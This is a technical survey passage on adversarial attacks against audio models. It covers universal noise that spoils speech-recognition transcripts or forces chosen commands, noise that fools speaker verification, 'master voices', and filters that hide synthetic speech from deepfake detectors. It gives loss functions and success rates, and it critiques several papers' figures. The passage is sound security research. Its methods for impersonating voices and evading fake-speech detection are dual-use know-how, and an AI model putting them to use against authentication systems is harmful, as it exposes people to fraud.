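Like the video classifiers, some audio models give a whole clip a single label, and universal noise works on them much as it does on image classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) attacked five networks that sort clips of up to about three seconds into ten kinds of everyday sound, such as gunshots. It compared an adapted version of the 2016 image algorithm with a new method that works on batches of clips. The new method minimises the loudness of the noise plus a penalty for every clip that keeps its correct label. Its untargeted noise fooled 83% to 92% of unseen clips, compared with 41% to 89% for the old algorithm. In the worst case, the old algorithm's noise fooled 91% of the training clips but only 41% of new ones. The old algorithm skips any clip that the current noise already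 fools, while the new method keeps using all of them. With only one training clip, the new method still changed 70% of the labels on average. Both methods also fooled a network that recognises one-second spoken commands, with success rates above 80%.

A recogniser that writes out whole sentences has no single label to change.

### From a waveform to text

At 16,000 samples per second, a ten-second recording contains 160,000 numbers. A recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, called frames, and measures the energy in different frequency bands within each one. The recognisers that Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) attacked in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* use 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, so ten seconds of sound become about 1,000 frames. A neural network then processes the sequence of frames,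 which is longer for longer recordings.

The transcript is much shorter, perhaps 150 letters, and the training data doesn't specify which frames belong to which letter. Many recognisers therefore learn with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC sums over all valid alignments between the frames and the text, so nobody has to label individual frames (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026, *GhostPrefix*).

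At each frame, the network assigns a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which stands for no new letter. An alignment picks one of these symbols per frame. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks turns the alignment into text. If a hyphen marks the blank, "hhi" and "h-i" both become "hi". A blank between two identical letters stops them from merging, so "l-l" becomes "ll".

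Suppose a recording has only three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| i | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Five alignments give the text "hi". The probability of each is the product of its three entries, for instance $0.7\times0.3\times0.6=0.126$ for "hhi". Their sum is the probability of the text:

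$$P(\text{hi})=\underbrace{0.126}_{\text{hhi}}+\underbrace{0.168}_{\text{hii}}+\underbrace{0.126}_{\text{h-i}}+\underbrace{0.084}_{\text{hi-}}+\underbrace{0.036}_{\text{-hi}}=0.54$$

The CTC loss is minus the logarithm of this sum, here about 0.62. In general, for a recording $x$ with $T$ frames and a text $y$,

$$\mathrm{CTC}(x,y)=-\log\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal A(y)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(\pi_t)$$

where $\mathcal A(y)$ is the set of alignments that reduce to $y$, and $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability at frame $t$ of the symbol that alignment $\pi$ picks there. Training lowers the loss for the correct text. An attacker who wants to spoil the transcript raises that same loss by changing the sound, and one who wants a particular sentence lowers the loss for that sentence.

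### How loud the noise is

Audio studies often give the size of the noise $v$ in decibels relative to the speech $x$:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(v)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|v_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

In a 16-bit recording, samples range from −32,768 to 32,767. If the speech peaks at 12,000 and the noise at 300, the noise's loudness relative to the speech is $20\log_{10}(300/12{,}000)\approx-32$ dB. Doubling the noise adds 6 dB, and at 0 dB the two peaks are equal. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) compares −32 dB with the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

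That comparison can make the noise seem quieter than it is, because the formula uses only the loudest sample of each signal. Speech constantly rises and falls in volume, while the noise may stay near its limit throughout. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 1,200 and the noise stays close to 300, the average gap is only 12 dB, and the noise may be louder than some quiet consonants.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares these average levels, but with the opposite sign, so a positive SNR means the speech is stronger than the noise. Noise with a relative loudness of −32 dB is faint, whereas a recording with an SNR of −7 dB contains more noise than speech. The untargeted noise from Abdoli and colleagues' new method had an average SNR of 19 to 30 dB.

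### Spoiling the transcript

Neekhara and colleagues computed untargeted universal noise for DeepSpeech, an early open recogniser that uses CTC. They count an attack as successful only if the character error rate (CER) exceeds 0.5, because a small misspelling such as "test sentense" is an error but of little use to an attacker. The CER is like the word error rate, but it counts characters, and here it compares the model's output on the perturbed recording with its output on the clean one.

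The rule does not count small edits that reverse a command. Changing "turn the light off" to "turn the light on" gives a CER of only 2/18 = 0.11.

Following the 2016 method for images, the algorithm goes through 5,000 recordings and makes a small addition $r$ to the noise $v$ for each one that $v$ doesn't yet spoil. For an image classifier, it was enough to find the nearest decision boundary. A recogniser makes a decision at every frame, and the CER gives no useful gradient because it counts whole characters. Neekhara and colleagues therefore minimise

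$$J(r)=c\,\|r\|_2^2-\mathrm{CTC}\big(x_i+v+r,\;C(x_i)\big),\qquad \|v+r\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

where $C(x_i)$ is the model's transcript of the clean recording $x_i$, and the constant $c=0.5$ sets how strongly the first term favours a small addition. The second term makes the original transcript less likely. At each step, the algorithm moves every sample of $r$ by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers $J$. Once the CER passes 0.5, it adds $r$ to $v$ and continues with the next recording.

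The noise has a fixed length of 150,000 samples, or about 9.4 seconds. Neekhara and colleagues trim it to fit shorter recordings and pad it with zeros for longer ones, which leaves the end of the speech clean. The padding should rarely have mattered in their tests, because the dataset contains 582 hours in 400,000 recordings, an average of 5.2 seconds each. The noise also has to start exactly when the recording starts. Liu, Innuganti and Yan point out that this kind of alignment fails with live speech.

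The table shows results on unseen recordings. The last two columns show how noise computed on DeepSpeech affects a recogniser based on WaveNet, which has a different architecture.

| Largest noise sample | Relative loudness | DeepSpeech: transcripts spoiled | DeepSpeech: mean CER | WaveNet: transcripts spoiled | WaveNet: mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56% | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
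| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72% | 0.82 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80% | 0.95 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89% | 1.11 | 42% | 0.47 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88% | 1.07 | 63% | 0.60 |

The noise hardly overfitted, since its success rate was at most three percentage points higher on the training recordings than on held-out ones. The mean character error rate (CER) of 1.11 implies that DeepSpeech often output extra text instead of outputting nothing. Random noise with the same peak amplitude affected DeepSpeech far less.

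Some of the figures may be unreliable. For the quietest noise, the paper's text gives a success rate of 65%, but its table gives 56%. The paper also gives the same rate, 80.47%, for a limit of 200 with both 1,000 and 5,000 training recordings, so either the additional recordings made no difference or one figure is misplaced.

Raising the loudness limit from 300 to 400 increased the success rate of transfer to WaveNet from 42% to 63% but had no further effect on DeepSpeech. Neekhara and colleagues compared their noise with random noise only on DeepSpeech, so any noise that loud may have caused some of the errors on WaveNet.

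Newer recognisers have long replaced DeepSpeech, so these figures are historical. Lu and colleagues repeated the attack in 2021 on three more accurate recognisers, using LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. On the cleaner of its two test sets, word error rates rose from 3–5% to 76–106%. This result isn't directly comparable with the one for DeepSpeech because they don't state how loud the noise was in this test. In most of their experiments, they let the noise use the full 16-bit range.

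Much of a sentence can remain correct despite a high word error rate. In one example, the recogniser turned "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said" into 22 mostly unrelated words, but kept "himself", "better" and "anything else he said". The usual count gives 16 errors against 13 reference words, a word error rate of 1.23, although 6 of the 13 words are correct and in order.

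### Forcing one sentence onto any speech

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) computed a separate signal for each recording that made DeepSpeech transcribe it as any phrase they chose. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and the altered waveform was more than 99.9% similar to the original. A signal made for one recording rarely works on others. Lu and colleagues computed five such signals, each for a different recording and meant to produce an empty transcript. On the two LibriSpeech test sets, the signals worked on average 0.7% and 2.7% of the time.

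The three-frame example shows why a chosen transcript is harder to obtain than a wrong one. If noise swaps the probabilities of "h" and "i" in the first frame, the probability of "hi" falls from 0.54 to 0.11, and the most likely symbols spell "i". Changing one frame is therefore enough to make the transcript wrong, but an empty transcript requires the blank to be the most likely symbol in all three. In a real recording, the noise has to suppress every word the speaker might say at any moment, and if the target is "thank you", it also has to produce those two words. Lu and colleagues count only exact matches, so an attempt fails if even one of the speaker's words remains in the transcript.

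They tested three recognisers with the same type of encoder but different ways of producing text:

- The CTC recogniser chooses a symbol at each frame independently of its choices at other frames.
- RNN-T, a recurrent neural network transducer, also moves through the recording frame by frame, but takes the text so far into account.
- LAS ("Listen, Attend and Spell") writes the text piece by piece. For each piece, an attention mechanism selects the relevant part of the recording, and the model stops when it outputs an end marker.

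The noise lasted four seconds. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether such noise exists at all, so they didn't try to hide it. The table gives the results for the cleaner test set.

| Recogniser | Empty transcript: loudness | Empty transcript: success | "thank you": loudness | "thank you": success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | −7.7 dB | 99.4% | −0.6 dB | 98.7% |
| RNN-T | +6.0 dB | 14.7% | +6.0 dB | 1.9% |
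| CTC | +6.0 dB | 3.3% | +6.0 dB | 0.0% |

Under attack, LAS directs its attention to the beginning of the recording, outputs the target and the end marker, and stops before transcribing the rest. The other two recognisers must process every frame, including those after the noise ends. LibriSpeech's training recordings last about 12 seconds on average, so the noise covers only a third of a typical one. On RNN-T, the attack succeeded far less often once a recording was longer than the noise.

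Lu and colleagues conclude that CTC recognisers are robust to this attack, but a result from the same year contradicts them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *CommanderUAP* that Zong and colleagues (2021) made DeepSpeech output five commands, each with its own noise, with a success rate of about 99% when the noise could be as loud as necessary.

Recording length explains part of the contradiction. Zong and colleagues used recordings of two to four seconds, which their noise covered completely. But more than a quarter of the recordings in Lu and colleagues' cleaner test set are equally short, and the noise didn't make the CTC recogniser write "thank you" for any of them. The optimisation probably matters too. Lu and colleagues trained on the whole collection. Most of its recordings were probably too long for the noise to succeed, and they may have dominated the gradient. Zong and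 colleagues started with one short recording and added another each time the noise worked on all the previous ones. The failure against CTC is therefore weak evidence that these recognisers resist noise that covers the whole utterance.

In a second stage, Zong and colleagues made the noise quieter by penalising its peak, and average success fell to 54%. Part of this drop came from their decision to require the noise to work on only 80% of the training recordings in this stage.

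Success also depends on the target sentence. Lu and colleagues measured this on LAS with noise placed before the speech instead of over it. "Hello" and "thank you" succeeded more than 99% of the time, the rarer words "carpe diem" 96%, and "to be or not to be" 67%. Adding "that is the question" reduced success to 1.6%, and a 26-word sentence never succeeded.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, CommanderUAP, targets Kaldi, an older type of recogniser. Kaldi's network assigns each frame to a small unit of sound, and separate components then turn the units into words. The attacker converts the command to synthetic speech and runs it through the network to find the target unit for each frame. These fixed targets are much like the target map in segmentation, whereas CTC leaves the timing of the letters open. The first stage of the optimisation removes the original words and the second builds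 the command. Across ten commands, the noise succeeded 65% of the time on average and 84% at best. In a listening survey, 98.8% of the responses reported no hidden command, but a listener can miss the command and still hear the noise.

### Recognisers pretrained on large collections

OpenAI trained Whisper, a family of speech recognisers, on 680,000 hours of recordings. Like LAS, Whisper uses an attention-based decoder to write the text piece by piece. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed universal noise on Whisper-small from 500 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 150 others. They also tested the same noise on DeepSpeech2 and three commercial recognisers without access to their gradients.

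A DUAP attack succeeds if the transcript is badly wrong, judged by the same character error rate (CER) threshold of 0.5 that Neekhara and colleagues use, but the optimisation pushes every recording towards one fixed sentence. Sun, Jin and colleagues argue that a fixed goal keeps the gradients more stable than pushing away from the correct text, and that the noise then transfers better. The noise must also make a speaker recogniser identify a chosen person.

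The next table compares DUAP with two earlier attacks in their own tests. AdvDDoS is an untargeted attack that uses several surrogate recognisers. The last column expresses the SNR as the ratio of noise power to speech power.

| Attack | Whisper-small | DeepSpeech2 | Three commercial recognisers | SNR | Power of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | −21.8 dB | 150 times the speech |
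| AdvDDoS | 92% | 100% | 18%, 54%, 37% | −10.2 dB | 10 times the speech |
| DUAP | 100% | 100% | 84%, 84%, 60% | −7.0 dB | 5 times the speech |

DUAP transfers better than AdvDDoS with weaker noise, which suggests that its optimisation contributes something beyond loudness. However, the noise has five times the power of the speech and is easy to hear, although the DUAP paper describes it as imperceptible. The optimisation includes a penalty based on which sounds are masked in human hearing, but a model that estimates listeners' ratings still gave the recordings only 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison also omits random noise of the same strength, which might spoil many transcripts by itself.

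The 100% on Whisper therefore can't be compared directly with the 89% on DeepSpeech, where the noise peaked 32 dB below the speech. It doesn't show that noise as faint as that used on DeepSpeech in 2019 would spoil a Whisper transcript. Sun, Jin and colleagues themselves find that universal attacks need a much larger perturbation budget against speech recognisers than against speaker recognisers.

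An attacker can also make pretrained recognisers output a chosen transcript, at least by playing a sound of about one second before the speech. Liu, Innuganti and Yan report an average success rate of 93% for this attack across 13 open models.

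## Speaker recognition and verification

A speaker recogniser should identify the same person whatever they say, unlike a speech recogniser, whose transcript should not depend on who is talking. Because a speaker recogniser gives one answer for the whole recording, the adversarial noise that fools it can be much fainter than noise that spoils a transcript.

### From a voice to a decision

*Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design of a speaker verification system. A neural network called the speaker encoder receives the recording, usually as a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time. A pooling step, such as averaging, combines the network's outputs across time into one embedding of fixed length, often a few hundred numbers. During training, a final layer assigns each recording to one of several thousand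 speakers. The developers then remove this layer and use the embedding, so the system can also handle people who weren't in the training data.

A new user enrols by recording a few samples, and the system stores their embeddings or the average. Later it compares the embedding $F(x)$ of a new recording $x$ with the stored one, $u$, often by cosine similarity:

$$s(F(x),u)=\frac{F(x)\cdot u}{\|F(x)\|_2\,\|u\|_2}$$

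The similarity $s$ is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the claimed identity if $s$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.

The four encoders that Marras and colleagues trained rejected 19% to 29% of genuine attempts at thresholds that accept 1% of impostors, even though each user had enrolled ten samples. The clips were only 2.6 seconds long. The equal error rate (EER), a common summary of accuracy measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, was 11% to 13%.

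Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. In identification, the speaker makes no claim, and the system picks the enrolled person whose voice is closest. If it has to pick someone, it applies no threshold, so a poor match wins as long as all the others are worse. An attack that works against identification may therefore still fail against verification, which requires the match to pass a threshold.

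Causing a false rejection is usually easier than causing a false acceptance. Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. A genuine recording 30 degrees from the stored voice only has to move another 23 degrees, in any direction away from that voice. An impostor's recording at 90 degrees has to move 37 degrees towards the stored voice. Untargeted attacks on identification are usually easier than targeted ones for the same reason.

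### A generator for short, repeating noise

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator to attack speaker identification. The generator turns any random vector of 100 numbers into a different working perturbation, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues used theirs to produce a single one. Each perturbation lasts 200 milliseconds, so the attacker repeats it to cover the recording and trims the excess. The training data were slices from random places in the speech, so the perturbation can't depend on starting at a particular word.

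The generator's parameters maximise

$$R-\lambda D,\qquad R=\min\Big(T,\;\max_{j\neq y}p_j-p_y\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the recogniser's raw score for speaker $j$, $y$ is the true speaker, and $D$ measures the distortion. $R$ is positive once some other speaker leads. The cap $T=10$ stops the optimisation from making an already wrong answer ever more confident. In the targeted version, $R$ is the chosen speaker's lead over everybody else, and the cap is 0, so the reward stops growing as soon as that speaker comes first.

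The table gives the results against SincNet, a recogniser that works directly on the waveform. PESQ is a standard estimate of how good the speech sounds, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Each targeted result is the average for five chosen speakers.

| Dataset | Speakers | Goal | Success | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 462 | Any wrong speaker | 97.0% | 49.9 dB | 3.00 |
| TIMIT | 462 | Chosen speaker | 97.2% | 48.5 dB | 2.48 |
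| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | Any wrong speaker | 96.3% | 31.2 dB | 2.33 |
| LibriSpeech | 2,484 | Chosen speaker | 64.1% | 29.9 dB | 2.11 |

Li and colleagues attribute the weak targeted result on LibriSpeech to its larger number of speakers. Success there also depended heavily on the target, ranging from 41% for one speaker to 96% for another. They describe even the faintest noise in the table as noticeable.

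Random noise also makes the model misidentify many speakers if it is loud enough, as the paper acknowledges, so the untargeted rates alone are weak evidence. At equal strength, the generated noise was mostly more effective than random noise, except that the longest version, 600 milliseconds, was less effective at SNRs above 52 dB, perhaps because it needed more training. The targeted results are stronger evidence, because random noise would rarely make the model pick one chosen person out of hundreds.

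### Training over simulated rooms

All these results come from adding noise to a file. In a room, the noise also picks up echoes. If $r[k]$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $k$ samples late, the microphone records the convolution

$$(x*r)[n]=\sum_k r[k]\,x[n-k]$$

The list of values $r$ is the room impulse response. Suppose the noise alternates between 4 and −4, and the room adds a single echo at half strength. If the echo arrives one sample late, it partly cancels the noise, which settles at 2 and −2. If it arrives two samples late, it reinforces the noise, which grows to 6 and −6. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels only about 2 centimetres in one sample, so a small change of position can change the result from one to the other.

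Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, therefore simulated the room during training. They attacked an x-vector system, a widely used type of speaker encoder, which identified 109 people with an accuracy of 92.8%. For each of the 109 they computed one second of noise, to be repeated over any recording, that should make the system name that person. In the notation used here, they minimise

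$$\mathbb E_{x,r}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\max_{i\neq t}P_i\big((x+\delta)*r\big)-P_t\big((x+\delta)*r\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of speaker $i$ and $t$ is the chosen one. To average over impulse responses, they draw one at random at every step, as Athalye and colleagues did with rotations and changes of light.

| Noise relative to speech | Added to the file | In the simulated room |
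|---|---|---|
| −18.8 dB | 99.95% | 90.2% |
| −23.3 dB | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| −34.0 dB | 83.8% | 78.3% |

In the simulation, noise trained without room impulse responses succeeded only 1.3% of the time, even at the loudest setting. A random guess among 109 people would be right 0.9% of the time, so the echoes removed practically all of the noise's effect. Training over impulse responses restored most of it, with success rates 6 to 12 percentage points lower than in the digital attack.

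The 90% comes from a simulation, although Xie and colleagues describe the attack as working over the air. They modelled one room of 5 by 5 by 3 metres, trained on 100 placements of loudspeaker and microphone, and tested on 20 others in the same room. They assume the attacker knows the room's layout. Their formula also passes the speech and the noise through the same impulse response, as if both came from one loudspeaker. If a hidden loudspeaker plays the noise while a person talks elsewhere in the room, the two sounds take different paths.

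"Real-time" refers to the time needed to launch the attack. Applying the precomputed noise took 0.015 seconds, while computing a new perturbation for one recording took at least 15 seconds. These times differ by a factor of at least 1,000, although the paper reports a factor of 100.

### Noise beside a person who is reading aloud

Some banking and payment apps ask the user to read out a text that changes each time, such as random numbers. The app then checks that the recording comes from a live person and not a loudspeaker, that the voice belongs to the claimed user, and that the words match the text. In *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the attacker read the text in person while a laptop played the adversarial noise.

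The noise works for any text, but only for one attacker's voice and one victim. It is less universal than the noise in the two earlier attacks, which is meant to work for any speaker. This limitation matters little because the attacker knows in advance who will be speaking.

The optimisation has two steps. The first uses 15 recordings $x_i$ of the attacker and minimises

$$L_1=\sum_{i=1}^{15}\max\big(\theta-s(F(x_i+\delta),u),\,-\kappa\big)$$

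where $u$ is the victim's enrolled embedding. The loss falls until the similarity exceeds the threshold by a safety margin $\kappa$. It contains nothing about the words, and the resulting noise makes many of them unrecognisable.

The second step starts from that noise and penalises the average size of its short-time Fourier transform, the calculation behind a spectrogram. Speech recognisers usually work from such frequency features. Because the transform is linear, adding the noise changes it by the noise's own transform, whatever the person says, so the penalty can be computed without a speech recogniser or a transcript. In effect, the penalty makes the noise quieter as long as the voice still passes.

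The next table shows digital attacks among 40 speakers from LibriSpeech. Without noise, the word error rate was 13.0%.

| Attacker and victim | Optimisation | Accepted as the victim | Word error rate | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gender | First step only | 98.4% | 32.3% | 16.9 dB |
| Same gender | Both steps | 98.7% | 19.4% | 23.7 dB |
| Different gender | First step only | 96.6% | 37.6% | 16.6 dB |
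| Different gender | Both steps | 96.4% | 21.5% | 22.3 dB |

The second step removes about two thirds of the additional word errors without making the attack less successful. Imitating someone of a different gender took more than twice as many iterations. Zhang and colleagues also trained on 773 impulse responses measured in real rooms and tested on 242 others. The attack succeeded about as often, but the louder noise they used in this experiment caused many more transcription errors.

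The physical test used impulse responses measured in a meeting room, where three volunteers read 15 new sentences 1.7 metres from the microphone. When the two men among them impersonated each other, the system accepted every attempt with the finished noise and 80% with the noise from the first step. The finished noise raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 15.0%. Gaussian noise with the same peak raised it to 17.8%, and the system accepted none of the attempts that used it.

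This is better evidence than a simulation, but it covers one room and very few people. The test had only 30 attempts, from two men with 15 sentences each, and even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%. The voice check is also only one of three checks an attack must pass. Recordings of the attack passed the replay check 67.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for earlier attacks that play the whole utterance through a loudspeaker. About a third of attempts would therefore fail the replay check, and others might be rejected for a misheard word.

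### One signal against the words and the voice

DUAP, the attack by Sun and colleagues that corrupts Whisper's transcripts, also makes speaker recognition models identify the speaker as someone the attacker chose. Sun and colleagues optimise the noise to minimise a weighted sum of three losses, for the transcript, the speaker and audibility.

Before combining the two tasks, they compared the gradient of each task with respect to the noise. The cosine between the gradients was close to zero, which they take to mean that the tasks don't conflict. That is reasonable, but with thousands of audio samples as dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so we learn little about speech from this result.

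Removing one loss at a time is more informative. Success rates in the table are averages over five speech recognisers and six speaker recognisers. The last column gives estimated listener ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version | Transcript spoiled | Chosen speaker named | SNR | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 85.6% | 99.9% | −6.96 dB | 1.63 |
| Without the transcript loss | 23.6% | 82.1% | +3.30 dB | 2.40 |
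| Without the speaker loss | 50.0% | 25.9% | −3.02 dB | 1.31 |
| Without the audibility loss | 86.0% | 100% | −7.04 dB | 1.63 |

Without the transcript loss, the noise has less than a tenth of the power, so most of the power goes to disrupting speech recognition. A plausible reason is that speaker encoders pool all moments of a recording into one embedding. A small shift in the same direction, repeated throughout the recording, therefore adds up, while the effects of the changing words average out. A transcript has no such average, so the noise has to disturb each word separately.

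The two losses also reinforce each other. Removing the speaker loss reduced the success rate against transcripts from 86% to 50%, which is unexpected given the near-zero cosine. The drop may be due to lower power, since the complete attack is 4 dB louder than the one without the speaker loss.

DUAP computes the speaker loss on three different encoders, so that the noise doesn't depend on one of them. Their losses can have very different scales. If one fluctuates between 4 and 6 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, a plain sum would mostly follow the first. DUAP therefore keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each encoder's loss $L_k$ and uses

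$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac{L_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)$$

If two encoders have mean losses of 5 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, then losses of 6 and 0.6 both count as 1. An encoder whose loss is below its recent average counts as 0, so the optimisation concentrates on the encoders against which the attack has recently become less effective.

The audibility loss relies on masking. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is why a conversation near a running tap is hard to follow. From the clean speech, DUAP estimates the level $T(t,f)$ below which a listener would not hear noise at time $t$ and frequency $f$. It penalises only the part of the noise above that level:

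$$\sum_{t,f}\max\big(0,\;|X_\delta(t,f)|-T(t,f)\big)$$

where $X_\delta$ is the short-time Fourier transform of the noise.

Masking suits an input-specific perturbation better than a universal one, because the masking level changes with every syllable and drops in every pause, while universal noise stays the same. In DUAP, the masking loss improved the SNR by only 0.07 dB and the estimated rating by less than 0.01. Weighting this loss more heavily raised the rating but sharply reduced the attack's success against speech recognition.

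DUAP's attack on speaker recognition succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all six encoders, including three not used in the optimisation. The attack by Xie and colleagues, recomputed for comparison, reached 73% on the encoder it was made for, 33% on one of the others and less than 4% on the remaining four. But DUAP's noise had more than 70 times as much power relative to the speech as theirs. Loudness alone isn't enough, since an even louder attack on transcripts never produced the chosen speaker. DUAP without the transcript loss is a fairer comparison. It succeeded 82% of the time with far weaker noise, though this was still louder than Xie and colleagues' noise.

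DUAP's speaker recognition tests all involve identifying a speaker from among 81 enrolled people. The paper presents speaker recognition as a way to prevent unauthorised access, but it doesn't report whether the altered recordings would pass a verification threshold.

### Master voices

The attacks described so far use one noise signal for many recordings, usually to imitate one person. Marras and colleagues instead look for one recording, a "master voice", that a verification system will match to many different users. The master voice is universal across users, though its noise may work only in the recording it was made for. Someone who finds a locked phone could try a master voice on it without knowing who the owner is or what they sound like.

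The attack exploits the fact that some voices naturally match many others. It starts from an ordinary recording and changes it to raise its average similarity to a collection of enrolled voices:

$$\max_w\;\frac1{mn}\sum_{u=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(F(w),f_{u,i}\big)$$

where $w$ is the altered recording and $f_{u,i}$ is the embedding of sample $i$ from person $u$. These people stand in for the unknown users of the attacked system. Marras and colleagues used 1,000 people for the optimisation and 1,000 others for the test, and treated men and women separately.

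At the strict threshold of 1% false acceptance, the original recordings matched on average 2.4% of the women and 0.4% of the men, while the master voices matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men. Marras and colleagues don't know why women are more vulnerable. Men made up 64% of the training speakers, but such an imbalance had little effect in other work the researchers cite.

These figures apply to an attacker with white-box access to the encoder. Master voices for women, made with stronger changes to the waveform, matched 90% of women on the encoder they were optimised on, but only 3% to 6% on three others, hardly more than ordinary voices did. Simulating playback through a loudspeaker, room and microphone reduced the match rate from 90% to 9%. Including this simulation in the optimisation raised the rate after playback to 39%, but transfer to other encoders stayed poor. None of the tests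 took place in a real room.

Changing the voice itself transfers better than adding noise. In another version of the attack, the attacker adjusts the speaker embedding that controls a voice-cloning program to produce synthetic speech that resembles many speakers. On LibriSpeech, this speech matched 38.5% of women on the encoder used for optimisation and 13% to 30% on the three others, compared with 4% to 8% for the starting voices. That test population contained only about 50 women, and the effect was weaker on the larger dataset.

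Because the attack aims to make one recording match many speakers, Marras and colleagues suggest that the system could also compare each recording with a background collection of other people's voices and reject it if it matches too many of them.

### Filters that disguise fake speech

An attacker with a good clone of the victim's voice may not need to fool the speaker encoder. But many systems add a second model that detects synthetic speech, so the attacker has to hide the traces that synthesis leaves. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) does this with a universal filter instead of added noise.

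The filter $m$ is a short list of numbers, and applying it is the same convolution that describes a room. For fake recordings $s_i$ that all come from one synthesis program, the attacker looks for the filter that makes the detector rate them as genuine:

$$\max_m\;\sum_i \mathrm{CM}(s_i*m)$$

Here $\mathrm{CM}$ is the detector's score, which is higher for speech that seems genuine. Unlike added noise, a filter fits a recording of any length and doesn't need to be aligned with the speech, because delaying the input delays the output by the same amount. The attacker only has to find between 65 and 4,097 numbers to define the filter.

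An unrestricted filter could distort the voice until it no longer matches the victim. Panariello and colleagues fix the filter's central coefficient at 1, so the original speech always passes through. The other coefficients add faint copies shortly before and after it. Longer filters give the attacker more freedom but add audible reverberation. One filter mainly weakened the sound around five frequencies, from 450 Hz to 8 kHz, presumably where that detector found traces of that program.

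They used half of the test recordings to compute a separate filter for each of 13 synthesis programs, and the other half to measure the detectors' equal error rates. The table gives the highest rate among seven filter lengths, which favours the attacker. AASIST and RawNet2 learn from the waveform alone, while the third detector builds on wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech.

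| Filter computed on | AASIST | RawNet2 | wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 detector | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

RawNet2 fails under every filter, and does slightly worse under the one made for AASIST than under its own. The filters transfer weakly to the other two detectors, and the one made for the wav2vec 2.0 detector even improves AASIST's detection of fakes.

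In a complete system, the fake also has to match the victim's voice. Filters of 257 numbers raised the error rate of a system that combines AASIST with speaker verification from 1.2% to 11.2%, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% when the wav2vec 2.0 detector replaced AASIST. Panariello and colleagues think that fooling this more complex detector takes so much distortion that the voice no longer matches the victim's.

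*Malacopula*, by Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), uses the filter to attack speaker verification. It also filters the square, cube and higher powers of the waveform, which lets it create new frequencies instead of only strengthening or weakening existing ones. Each filter is made for one synthesis program and one victim. The filters made fake voices more likely to pass verification with three encoders, including one not used in the optimisation. However, the detector AASIST caught the filtered fakes more easily than the unfiltered ones for 11 of the 13 programs, and estimated speech quality fell from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2. Imitating a voice and evading a detector thus seem to require different filtering.

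Both filters have since been used in a public competition for fake-speech detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, in which 7 of the 16 attacks in the final evaluation use one filter or both. Malacopula filtering made the least effective of the unfiltered attacks a greater threat to the organisers' speaker verification. A 2026 paper by Wang, Delgado and colleagues, with the same main title, reports the results of 53 teams. Many detectors did well, but they performed worse under the adversarial attacks and on speech compressed by neural codecs. *2D-Malafide* (2024) extends the idea to images by applying small two-dimensional filters to fake faces.

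Ordinary audio processing may be enough for an attack, without an optimised filter. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) searched for chains of processing steps, such as compression, noise, reverberation and simulated internet calls, that fool the commercial detector of their company, Resemble AI. Some chains reliably changed the detector's classification while the speech stayed intelligible and the voice recognisable. They now retrain the detector on such cases.

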